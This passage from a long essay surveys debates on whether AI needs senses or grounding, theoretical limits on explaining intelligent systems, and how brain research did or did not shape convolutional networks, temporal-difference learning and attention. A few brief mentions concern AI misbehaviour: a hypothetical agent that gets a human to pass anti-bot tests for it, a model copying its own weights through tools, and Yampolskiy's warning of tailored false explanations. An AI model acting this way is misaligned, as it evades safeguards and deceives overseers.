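2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Whether language models lack senses depends on what a sense is. Chalmers finds three elements in ordinary senses: input from outside, a certain kind of experience, and a picture-like form of representation. His working definition requires only the first, so a language model's text input counts as a sense. He would reject the argument even if text input didn't count, because he denies that thought requires senses.

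Chalmers states that premise precisely as the claim that, necessarily, anything that thinks at a given time was able to sense at that time or earlier. This allows for people who lose their senses and go on thinking. Because the premise covers every possible thinker, it is much easier to refute than a claim about humans alone. Aquinas accepted the claim for humans but believed that angels could think without senses.

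A single possible counterexample would refute the claim that thought needs senses, and Chalmers offers the "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna held that this man would still affirm his own existence. The floating man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers suggests imagining an AI with no senses at all that thinks only about arithmetic. It might judge that one plus one is two, then prove that there are infinitely many primes.

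He then argues that if we can conceive of such a being, it is possible unless something defeats the inference. One potential defeater is that thinking has a hidden nature that involves the senses, much as water turned out to be H2O. In that case the AI would be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that a machine that schminks would be on a par with a person who thinks. Other potential defeaters are theories that tie thought to sensory experience, the environment or the body, but such a theory would rule out a pure thinker only if it applied to all thoughts. Chalmers finds the versions that apply to all thoughts implausible. Sensory experience may well be part of the concept "red", for example, but it is much less likely to be part of the concept "two".

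Chalmers admits that these quick arguments are "far from conclusive". A pure thinker is easy to imagine partly because the thought experiment leaves out how the thinker got its concepts. He also accepts that a human born without any working senses, including the bodily ones, would very probably never learn to think. The thought experiment therefore gives engineers no guidance on how to build such a mind, but it does cast doubt on the claim that a mind without senses is impossible.

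#### What a pure thinker could not think

Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker would have serious limitations. It could think about logic, mathematics, causes, truth and itself, and wonder whether something outside it was causing its thoughts. But it could not fully possess concepts such as "red", "loud" and "painful", or understand how to ride a bicycle. It could understand space mathematically, but perhaps not as people perceive it. It could not think "that one" about an object in front of it. It could think about Barack Obama only as whoever fits a certain description, because it would have no connection to him.

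Language would remove some of these limits. If a pure thinker could also read and write, it could learn that Obama was president and came from Hawaii, and then think about him much as newspaper readers think about people they have never met. It still wouldn't fully grasp "red". Chalmers compares the thinker to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room.

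#### Needing senses and being helped by them

Senses might improve thought even if thought can exist without them. They seem to help people, who sometimes do better at mathematics when they can picture the problem. Chalmers found little sign of a similar benefit in language models. The version of GPT-4 that handled images and the text-only version performed about equally well on standardised tests such as law school exams. He also argues that a powerful enough text-only model should do about as well as one trained on images if developers converted all those images into text for it.

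The exam results are weak evidence about anything other than exams, because people have written a great deal about law and much less about tasks such as fitting a sofa through a doorway. Chalmers's point about converted images also partly supports his opponents, because a written description of an image still depends on someone or something having sensed the scene. As he acknowledges, this is indirect sensory grounding, though a text-only model can have it.

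### Whether text already connects a model to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière turn this indirect connection into a theory of how a language model's internal states could be about things. They call their version of Harnad's puzzle the vector grounding problem, because neural networks compute with vectors rather than symbols. The problem is how a list of numbers could refer to anything in the world without a person to interpret it.

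Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer combines information with function. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke does not represent fire unless some system uses it as a sign. A representation must also be capable of being wrong, so it needs a function that it can fail to perform. They take their account of function from biology. The function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping blood helped animals with hearts survive. Similarly, a state inside a network gets its function from whatever training selected it to do.

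Text carries information about the world, because its patterns depend partly on the world that its writers perceive and act in. It is harder to show that a model's states have the function of tracking the world, because next-token prediction is scored only against other text. But developers often then train the model on people's judgements of which answers are more accurate. This makes success depend on the facts, so it favours internal states that help the model get them right. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that next-token prediction alone could give states this function in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the board is an efficient way to predict the next move.

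The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that models are already impressive without this stage of training, so it would be odd if something so marginal made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière replied that the quality of a model's output and whether that output has intrinsic meaning are "orthogonal issues". Simple animals can have meaningful internal states, and a complex system could produce impressive output without any.

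Harnad's principles suggest a more serious objection. People can refer to enriched uranium through testimony, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, but they understand that testimony because they have already connected simpler words, such as "metal" and "heavy", to things they have seen and handled. A text-only model has no such words to start from. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that they are explaining reference, not claiming that models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions whether that emphasis on reference is justified. Both sides accept that text is connected to the world through the people who wrote it, but they disagree about whether a model that learns from the text acquires its own connection.

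### Grounding without a body

In January 2026, Ma and Narayanan proposed a compromise in which intelligence requires grounding but does not require a body. They define intelligence as a combination of four abilities and ask what each one needs:

- Motivation needs grounding, because symbols alone do not make one state of the world better than another.
- Prediction does not need grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from statistics.
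- Understanding causes needs interaction with an environment that has consistent rules, which can be digital.
- Learning from experience needs feedback about which results are good, and this can come from people or software.

As an example, they imagine a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It can browse the internet, keep files and write its own tools, so it might sell code fixes and then do more of whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers the money, completes identity checks and gets the agent past tests meant to block bots. The agent comes up with all the ideas, but it is effectively using the human's body for these steps.

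Ma and Narayanan cite Harnad for their definition of grounding but use the word much more broadly than he does. For them, grounding is a consistent causal link between symbols and something outside them, and they think people's ratings of a model's answers can provide it. Harnad's behavioural test is whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. Ratings can teach a model which answers people prefer, but they don't enable it to recognise a horse, for example.

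The two meanings are closest for words about the digital world. An agent that can find, compare, open and describe files arguably passes Harnad's test for the word "file", even without sense organs, but it would fail the test for "horse". Harnad's full standard requires a robot that can deal with objects and hold a conversation as well as people do, so grounding in his sense is hardly possible without a body.

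Part of the confusion comes from Ma and Narayanan's use of "value" in two senses. They define grounding as giving symbols values, meaning what the symbols stand for, but their arguments about motivation and learning are about what is good or bad for a goal. A chess program can learn which positions are good from wins and losses alone, without a symbol for anything outside the game. Their case against the need for a body is stronger, because it depends only on finding the four abilities in a digital agent. But they expect AI to arise first in systems with bodies, and concede that learning physical intuition without a body might be too inefficient to be practical.

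### Which versions make predictions about ability

An argument about meaning bears on general AI only if a lack of meaning would make a system worse at something. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory does not imply that it would. They imagine an untrained network that happens to have exactly the same weights as a trained one. The untrained network's states would refer to nothing because they have no history, but the two networks would behave identically, so no test of ability could detect grounding in this sense.

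Harnad recognised the distinction in 1990. He wrote that symbol grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to model the mind, and that if ungrounded symbols could produce all the performance AI researchers want, there would be no reason to demand more. But he blamed the lack of grounding for absurd mistakes, such as a program not knowing that a phone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room, and he predicted that adding more symbols would only postpone the next mistake. In his 2025 paper, he grants that GPT-4 can do an astounding amount but says it lacks grounding and the feeling of understanding.

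In slides for a debate, Chalmers (2023), in *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, separated behaving as if one understands from having the experience of understanding. He thought that current models might do the former without the latter, and that asking whether they "really" understand eventually becomes a question about words. Several other versions of the claim do make predictions about behaviour:

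| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone cannot teach meaning (Bender and Koller) | A model that trains only on text will fail when someone needs practical help with an unfamiliar problem | Such a model gives advice that works |
| Skilled action must come before abstract thought (the embodied tradition) | A machine without bodily skills will not reason at a human level | A machine reasons well but cannot handle objects |
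| Understanding causes requires interaction (Ma and Narayanan) | A system that only learns to predict will not foresee the effects of unfamiliar actions | It foresees them reliably |
| Senses raise thought to a level that text cannot reach (a view Chalmers doubts) | Adding images will improve answers to purely verbal questions, even if a text-only model has the same information | The two models do equally well |

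Chalmers's own claim that a being without sight cannot fully grasp "red" is harder to classify. When Mary leaves her room and sees colour for the first time, she gains a new experience, but Chalmers doubts that a perfect reasoner in her position could answer any question she couldn't answer before. If he is right, the missing part of the concept would not show up in what she says. Mary is an ideal case, but experiments on people blind from birth and on models that learn only from text can show how much real learners pick up about colour without seeing it.

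## Theoretical limits on understanding an intelligent system

The strong claim about opacity is that no amount of research will ever explain a general AI. A theorem could support this claim because theorems hold whatever tools people invent later. Several theorems limit what anyone can predict or prove about a program. But a program can be impossible to predict and still easy to explain, so each theorem needs checking to see whether it rules out explanation or only prediction.

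### When the simplest description is the thing itself

In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann started from McCulloch and Pitts's result that a network of their simplified nerve cells can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. He asked whether people could write such descriptions. Describing how to recognise triangles with three straight sides is easy, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps in the sides, or with only a shaded interior, and covering each kind makes the description longer. Recognising triangles is also only a tiny part of what he called visual analogy, the general ability to see that one shape resembles another. He saw no basis for saying whether a definition of visual analogy would take thousands of volumes, millions, or an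 impractical number.

He concluded that it was "possible that the connection pattern of the visual brain itself" was the simplest definition of visual analogy. This is more cautious than claiming that nobody can understand the brain. He offered no proof, he was not discussing the whole mind, and he still believed that the way to understand the nervous system was through a new, essentially logical theory. In the discussion after the lecture, he guessed that people could describe everything the nervous system visibly does in ten or twenty years, but he worried that a network built from that description might be too large for the physical universe.

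The later idea of Kolmogorov complexity makes the conjecture more precise. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length, in bits (binary digits), of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than a list of the flips. The reason is that there are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits but only 2^*n* − 1 programs shorter than *n* bits, so at least one string of every length has no shorter program. By the same count, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. In these terms, von Neumann was suggesting that the wiring of the visual brain is more like the coin flips than the alternating digits.

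The human genome is some evidence against von Neumann's conjecture, at least for the wiring people are born with. The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so the instructions for growing a brain must be much shorter than its wiring diagram. Von Neumann himself thought that genes probably contain only "general pointers, general cues". Chance and experience then add a great deal to the wiring, so his conjecture could still be true of an adult brain.

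Even a short recipe for a system might not explain much about how it works. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without human games. Anyone who repeated its training exactly, with the same code and random numbers, would get the same tens of millions of weights, so the weights have low Kolmogorov complexity for their size. But nobody can work out from the recipe why the program chooses one move over another.

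A popular version of this worry is the saying that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. George Pugh printed the saying in a 1977 book, crediting it to his father, Emerson Pugh, and dating it to about 1938. It assumes that a mind can only understand things simpler than itself. That is doubtful even for one person working alone, because understanding something rarely means holding every part of it in mind at once. It is more doubtful for thousands of researchers who each study a different part and write down what they find.

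### How complex a powerful predictor has to be

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a sufficiently general predictor has to be complex. He studied prediction because an agent that wants good results has to predict what its actions will lead to. His proof uses three definitions:

- A sequence is an endless list of 0s and 1s that some program can generate.
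- A predictor is a program that takes any finite string of 0s and 1s and always returns a 0 or a 1 as its prediction of the next symbol.
- A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, its predictions are always right.

Legg gave his predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so whatever they can't do is not for lack of computing power.

No predictor can learn every sequence, because for each predictor there is a sequence in which every symbol is the opposite of the one predicted. For example, a predictor that starts by predicting 0 and then repeats the last symbol it received is always wrong on the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

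1. Before any symbols, it predicts 0, so the sequence starts with 1.
2. After 1, it predicts 1, so the next symbol is 0.
3. After 10, it predicts 0, so the next symbol is 1.

The result is 101010…, a simple pattern that this predictor gets wrong every time. The same method defeats any predictor, however sophisticated. Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help much. If the sequence always uses the symbol the predictor is less likely to choose, the predictor does no better than coin flips.

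This contrarian sequence can't be much more complex than the predictor. A program that generates it needs only the predictor's own code and a few extra lines to run it and flip the answer. The theorem follows:

1. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence whose Kolmogorov complexity is at most *n*.
2. It cannot learn its own contrarian sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above *n*.
3. The contrarian sequence's complexity is at most the predictor's complexity plus a small constant, *c*.
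4. So the predictor's complexity is greater than *n* − *c*.

A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must have a complexity of about a million bits.

#### A complex predictor that is easy to understand

Legg also showed that a predictor can come close to this minimum. His predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits side by side, finds one whose output matches the symbols so far, and predicts whatever that program outputs next. But some programs get stuck and never produce any more output, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg therefore stores one number in the predictor, *h*, which is the number of programs of up to *n* bits that never get stuck. At each step, the predictor waits until *h* programs have produced enough output and then ignores the others. After enough symbols, only the programs that never get stuck can reach the required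 length, so those are the *h* programs it uses.

If *n* is 10, there are 2,047 possible programs, so *h* fits into 11 bits. If *n* is a million, *h* needs about a million bits, while the rest of the design hardly grows. Almost all of the predictor's complexity is then in *h*, which no general method can compute. Yet anyone can understand what the predictor does, why it works and what *h* is for without knowing its value. So a system can be extremely complex and still be understandable. A trained model may well be harder to understand, because its complexity is spread over billions of weights and nobody chose what each one does.

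#### Which sequences the theorem covers

The theorem is about predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences that nothing in the world would produce. Many complex sequences are easy to learn. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however long and random its beginning.

Legg proved that sequences requiring a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute. One short, fixed predictor can learn any sequence if a program generating it always reaches the *n*th symbol in fewer than 2^*n* steps from some point on. Any program generating a sequence that this predictor cannot learn must keep exceeding that limit, which by the 300th symbol is about 10^90 steps, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A general AI would hardly need to predict such sequences, so the theorem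 does not show that a general AI must be complex.

However, the short predictor is too slow to use. After 100 symbols, it would have to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or more than 10^60 steps in total. A real system has to be fast as well as general. Legg's contrarian argument also works when the measure of complexity includes running time, because flipping an answer takes almost no time, but it still concerns every sequence up to some limit of complexity. He thought that realistic restrictions on both the sequences and the predictors would make the analysis much harder. The size of today's best models is engineering evidence, though not proof, that a fast predictor of human text may have to be complex.

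### Powerful predictors that nobody can prove to be powerful

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable if it is rich enough for arithmetic and a program could list it. Legg found statements of this kind about predictors. If such a set of axioms proves only true statements, then for large enough *n* it can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, even though some predictors do.

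1. Someone could write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds a proof of this kind, and then outputs the predictor.
2. That search program would be short. It would need the axioms, some code and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down.
3. The predictor's complexity could be no greater than the length of the program that produced it.
4. But a predictor this powerful must have a complexity of about *n*.
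5. When *n* is large enough, steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so there is no such proof.

Suppose the axioms and code take 1,000 bits and *n* is a million. Writing "one million" in binary takes 20 bits, so a program of 1,020 bits would produce a predictor with a complexity of about a million bits, which is impossible. Legg estimated that for reasonable choices of axioms, the proofs become impossible when *n* is around 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is about one sentence of text.

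Legg expected that developing very general predictors would at some point become mainly experimental, because the theory would be too hard to work with. Much of modern AI has gone this way, with engineers training a model and then testing what it can do. But his theorem rules out proof of only one very demanding guarantee, and this limit may matter little for understanding a predictor. His own near-optimal design provably works when *h* has the right value, but once *n* is large, nobody can prove that any particular value is the right one. A builder could therefore understand exactly how such a predictor works and still be unable to prove that a given copy is correct.

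### Proofs about particular programs

Under Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of behavior. The theorem applies to any property of what a program does, rather than how it is written, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

No checker can always tell whether a program will crash. Suppose one could. To find out whether some program P ever finishes, a programmer could write a new program that runs P in a sealed-off environment, where P's own errors can't crash the new program, and then crashes on purpose. The new program would crash only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

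Rice's theorem still allows a method that gives correct answers about many programs and no answer about the rest. It also allows proofs about particular programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a large example, in which Anthropic's model Claude, in a collaboration with a company called Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

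The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it fail. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never have covered them all. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

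These proofs also show that people can be certain about a program's behaviour without understanding it much better. Software can check the proofs, but there are too many lines for anyone to read them all. According to OpenNET, they run to about 180 million lines in total, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction.

The guarantees are also narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that they apply to 239 specified starting points in the libraries and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work in software verification, point out that any proof covers only its own model and specification. They think that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove.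 Specifying that a program must not crash is fairly easy, but nobody has a comparable specification of honest advice. This may be a bigger obstacle to guarantees about a general AI than Rice's theorem.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a transformer that produces a single token, because the computation always finishes and there are only finitely many inputs of the permitted length. In principle, someone could try them all, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible inputs of just 100 tokens. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, which a clever enough proof can sometimes avoid, as it did with the libraries.

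### Whether a system can contain a complete account of itself

People sometimes argue that no system can contain a full model of itself. The model would be part of the system, so it would have to include a model of the model, and so on without end. If that were right, no AI or person could give a complete explanation of how they work.

Von Neumann considered a similar puzzle in his 1948 lecture. It seems that a machine could only build machines simpler than itself, because it would have to contain a complete description of the new machine as well as the equipment to build it. But living things reproduce, and over long periods their descendants have sometimes become more complex. He resolved the puzzle by designing a machine with these parts:

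- A constructor builds whatever machine an instruction describes.
- A copier duplicates any instruction without having to interpret it.
- A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and inserts the duplicate instruction into the newly built machine.

If the instruction describes the machine's own constructor, copier and controller, the machine builds these parts again and adds a copy of the instruction, so the new machine is identical to the old one. The copier duplicates the instruction, so the instruction doesn't have to describe itself and, as von Neumann pointed out, "no vicious circle is involved".

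Stephen Kleene had already proved a more general result about programs in 1938. By his recursion theorem, for any computation that takes the text of a program as its input, there is a program that performs that computation on its own text. A program can therefore obtain its complete text and then count the characters, say, or search for a particular instruction. The same trick works in English:

> Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

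Anyone who follows the instruction will write out all of it, including the quotation. The quoted part is only half of the text, but using it twice produces the whole. So a system can have a complete description of itself without an endless series of ever smaller models inside it.

A language model does not normally receive its own weights as input. But with software tools and access to the file that stores them, it could read or copy them. It would then be in the same position as its builders, who already have the file. A complete description of a system can be a starting point for explaining it, but is not itself an explanation. Separately, only experiments can show whether real models' accounts of their own reasoning are accurate.

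#### What a system cannot predict about itself

Self-knowledge is still limited, because a running system cannot in general predict what it will do faster than it does it. Suppose a method is meant to predict any program's yes-or-no answer before the program gives it. By Kleene's theorem, a programmer could write a program that obtains its own text, applies the method to it, and gives the opposite answer. The method either gets this program wrong or takes too long. The program uses the same trick as Legg's contrarian sequence, and it defeats predictions by the builders as well as by the system itself.

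The limit rules out only a method that can predict every program, and many programs are easy to predict. If a program counts to a billion and then prints "done", anyone who reads it knows the result long before it finishes. The limit also applies to predicting programs, not to explaining them. Apart from the prediction method, the contrarian program is a few lines long, and its author can explain what it does and why the method cannot predict it.

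### Yampolskiy's case for unexplainability

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that some decisions of a superintelligent AI can never be explained, even in principle. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it.

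He gives the example of a neural network that uses 100 facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a mortgage. An explanation that lists all 100 facts and all the weights would be accurate but useless. An explanation that mentions only the top two facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

Some short explanations are completely accurate. Suppose a simpler system adds up points and approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant's income and debts contribute −10 points, and the other 98 facts can add at most 6 in total. "Refused because of income and debts" is exactly right, because the other facts could not have changed the result. Another applicant might be refused because of dozens of small disadvantages, which no such short explanation could capture. The example supports Yampolskiy's definition, which covers only "certain decisions", but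 not his later conclusion that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. His paper contains a counterexample, in which a chess program explains why it sacrificed its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves.

#### The arguments from compression and from Gödel

Yampolskiy also argues mathematically that some decisions cannot be explained. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole model while keeping all the information relevant to the decision, so he treats explaining as a form of lossless compression. The counting argument shows that some data cannot be compressed, and he concludes that some decisions cannot be explained either. But it doesn't show that an AI's decisions are among the incompressible data. Most random strings of letters barely compress, while ordinary English compresses well because it is full of patterns. A network that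 performs well on new examples must also have picked up some patterns, though people may not easily recognise them.

Yampolskiy considers an AI that restricts itself to decisions it can explain. He objects that it would then no longer make the best decisions, which could itself be dangerous. He may be right, but this means builders could make a system explainable by giving up some performance. They might accept that trade-off for mortgage decisions, or for any others where mistakes are hard to notice.

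Yampolskiy's argument from Gödel compares decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs. Some true conjectures have no proof, so he infers that some decisions have no explanation. But "explanation" can mean two things. One is a proof that a decision was correct, which is how he describes an ideal explanation, and Gödel's theorem may well rule that out in some cases. The other is an account of how the system arrived at the decision. Every decision a computer makes results from a finite series of steps, and a record of those steps is a proof that the program produced that output. The record might be too long for anyone to read, but that limit doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem.

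Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by Arthur Charlesworth, which implies that no agent can meet a "rigorous and deductive" standard of comprehending itself. He reasons that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself. But the theorem also applies to people, including people who make mistakes, and a person can still explain correctly how they did a long division. So a system that fails such a strict standard could still explain a good deal about itself accurately.

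#### The limits of human readers

A more practical argument is that people may not be clever enough to understand an intelligent system. Yampolskiy points out that human short-term memory holds about seven items, while a machine might hold a trillion. He thinks no one could understand a concept that requires an IQ above 250, because no one has ever scored that high, and that the real limit may be much lower. He says a superintelligence trying to explain itself to people would be like a parent who tells a five-year-old where babies come from and has to leave out most of the biology.

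This could well be true of some decisions. The 180 million lines of proof for the software libraries are already more than anyone could read, and they concern programs far simpler than a general AI. But the claim is a conjecture about people, and no theorem establishes their limits. Anyone with paper and patience can multiply two 50-digit numbers and understand every step, though nobody can do it in short-term memory. Researchers can also divide a long explanation among themselves or use other software to summarise and check it. And a simplified explanation can be true though incomplete, like the parent's account of a seed and an egg.

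Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could invent false explanations tailored to what each person finds convincing. People might then believe they understood a decision when they did not, even if a true and comprehensible explanation existed.

### The reply that intelligence is not ineffable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree with Yampolskiy, though they are at least as worried about AI as he is. They believe that building superintelligence with current methods would kill everyone, but they argue that intelligence can be understood in principle. They make this argument in *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable* (2025), an essay that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

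Yudkowsky and Soares think claims that something can never be explained have such a poor record that nobody should trust a new one without strong evidence. Many scientists, for example, once thought physics and chemistry could never explain life, and the physicist Lord Kelvin still defended a "vital principle" in 1903. This record is a good reason to be suspicious of the claim that general AI must remain opaque to its builders, but it can't settle the matter by itself, because mathematicians have proved that some goals are impossible, such as a general test for whether programs finish.

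Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that intelligence has regularities that people could discover. Bees can build hives but not dams, whereas human brains evolved in people who chipped stone handaxes, and much the same brains later designed nuclear reactors. If intelligence had no general principles, each new task should have needed its own specialised brain area. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention people with amnesia who tell the same joke several times, word for word, which suggests to them that the brain is repeating a stable computation that someone could in principle trace. They add that a person's mother can predict their behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain can, so there must be some structure that the models don't capture. These examples are good evidence that such structure exists, but weaker evidence that it will be simple, since the mother can't explain what happens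 in her child's brain.

They also argue that researchers have already made progress, and cite Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction as one example. The theory gives an exact meaning to the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. It weighs every program that could have produced the data so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Legg describes the theory as highly elegant, and it can learn any sequence that a program can generate. But no computer can carry it out, and Legg proved that no computable predictor can be simple and also learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. People can thus understand ideal prediction very well while the machines that approximate it remain messy.

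IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people understand how it works. Programmers wrote its code by hand, so they can inspect any part and see how it contributes to the whole. A system can therefore outperform every human at a hard task without being opaque. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and nobody has built a general AI this way.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a language model might have no short, complete description. The machinery behind a single habit could occur in a thousand places in the network, and scientists might still find ChatGPT hard to understand after decades of study. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the model to a burning log. People may never be able to say which splinter will become the first ember to drift away, but they know what fire is, why it happens and how to control it. Similarly, builders might understand the general principles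 by which a model works without being able to trace every answer it gives. That would refute the strong claim about opacity. It is also compatible with von Neumann's view, since he hoped for a theory of very complex machines even though he doubted that anyone could put visual analogy into words.

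## The record of how capable AI was built

IBM's programmers understood Deep Blue because they had written every part of it. Researchers built the most capable systems of 2026 differently, and their method bears on two of the three claims. If they copied the brain, that would be some evidence that general AI has to resemble one. If they succeeded without first understanding intelligence, people can build powerful systems they cannot explain.

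Researchers disagree about how much of the brain's design engineers used in building AI, though few people deny that the brain inspired it. Gershman checked two of the most famous examples of this influence against the original research and concluded that ideas moved mostly from AI to neuroscience.

### Convolutional networks

The convolutional network, which searches an image for the same small features at every position, is probably the best historical example of borrowing from the brain. Around 1960, Hubel and Wiesel described two main types of cell in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells respond to a light or dark bar at a particular place, while complex cells respond to one anywhere within a wider area. The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima based a network called the neocognitron on these findings and published it in 1980. One layer detects features, the next registers whether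 each feature is present anywhere nearby, and the pattern repeats. Later layers therefore respond to larger shapes and depend less on exact position.

According to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), the neocognitron also introduced weight sharing, in which detectors at different positions use the same weights. For example, a detector that covers 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights and fits in 9,216 positions in an image of 100 by 100 pixels. If each position had its own detector, the network would need 230,400 weights and would have to learn to detect edges separately at each position. Weight sharing reduces the number of weights to 25, and the network has to learn to detect edges only once.

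Fukushima's network learned by local rules, without being given the right answers. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues kept its shared weights but replaced the local rules, one of its more brain-like features, with backpropagation. Their network learned to read handwritten digits. In 2012 a much larger network of this kind won the ImageNet competition for labelling photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up.

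Weight sharing assumes that the detectors in a layer are shifted copies of one another, a property called shift invariance. Gershman points out that Hubel and Wiesel's own data contradict this assumption. In their 1959 paper, some simple cells responded to light in a long, narrow centre and were suppressed by light in broad areas on either side. Others had a large centre with narrow flanks, and some had only two regions, side by side. The area of the visual field that a cell responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, which is a wide range given that the sharpest part of human vision covers about 1 degree. Thirty-six cells responded to only one eye, while nine responded to either. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also reported that these areas get larger further from the centre of gaze, so even the typical detector changes with position.

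The assumption that made convolutional networks practical was therefore wrong about the brain. The networks did take their general plan of small detectors feeding into larger ones from Hubel and Wiesel, but that plan can be stated in one sentence. Every model simplifies, but leaving out the variation between cells turned out to be very useful.

### Temporal-difference learning

Some rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. A chess player who loses on move 60 has to work out which earlier move was to blame. Temporal-difference learning deals with this by comparing each prediction with the next one, which the learner makes slightly later and with more information. In its simplest form, the rule is:

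new value = old value + *α* × (reward + next value − old value)

The value of a situation is the total reward the learner expects from then on, and *α* sets the size of each correction. Suppose an animal hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets food worth 1. The values of the tone and the light both start at 0, and *α* is 0.5.

1. On the first trial, the tone leads to a light with a value of 0, so the tone's value stays at 0. The light leads to food, so its value rises to 0.5.
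2. On the second trial, the tone leads to a light with a value of 0.5, so the tone's value rises to 0.25. The light's value rises to 0.75.
3. On the third trial, the tone's value rises to 0.5 and the light's to 0.875.

The expectation of food spreads backwards to the tone, even though food never directly follows the tone. Much of modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, depends on this method or methods derived from it.

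The example resembles Pavlov's experiments with dogs, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who did much to develop the theory, studied animal learning. To find out whether the animal data led them to the algorithm, Gershman compared two of their publications on conditioning, from 1981 and 1990. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the later one used temporal-difference learning. In between, they had gradually clarified the problem a learning machine has to solve.

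Most of the relevant neuroscience came even later. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague linked the error in the rule, the part in brackets, to the activity of dopamine cells. These cells fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward does not arrive.

Gershman's comparison suggests that the animal data were not enough to produce the algorithm. The data may still have mattered, because researchers with no interest in conditioning might never have framed the problem as one of successive predictions. But the data Sutton and Barto used were mostly about how animals behave, not how their brains are built, so their work is much better evidence that psychology influenced AI than that AI copied the brain.

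### Where attention came from

The transformer's self-attention, despite its psychological name, began as a solution to an engineering problem. In 2014 a typical neural translation system used one network to read a sentence word by word and compress it into a single fixed-length vector. A second network then generated the translation from that vector. Compressing long sentences this way lost too much information.

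Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this bottleneck in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). They gave the second network access to a vector for every word of the original. Before producing each new word, the network weighted those vectors by relevance, much as self-attention does. In an email that Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau recalled that the idea was inspired by translation exercises at school, where his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. He credited Bengio with naming it "attention" late in the writing of the paper.

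So a person's behaviour influenced the design, but no finding about nerve cells did. The next step made the design less like a brain. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google, removed the word-by-word reading and kept the attention. A major reason was speed. A network that takes words in order, as a person hearing a sentence must, cannot process the tenth word until it has processed the ninth. The new network, called a transformer, can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips very well.

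### What citations show

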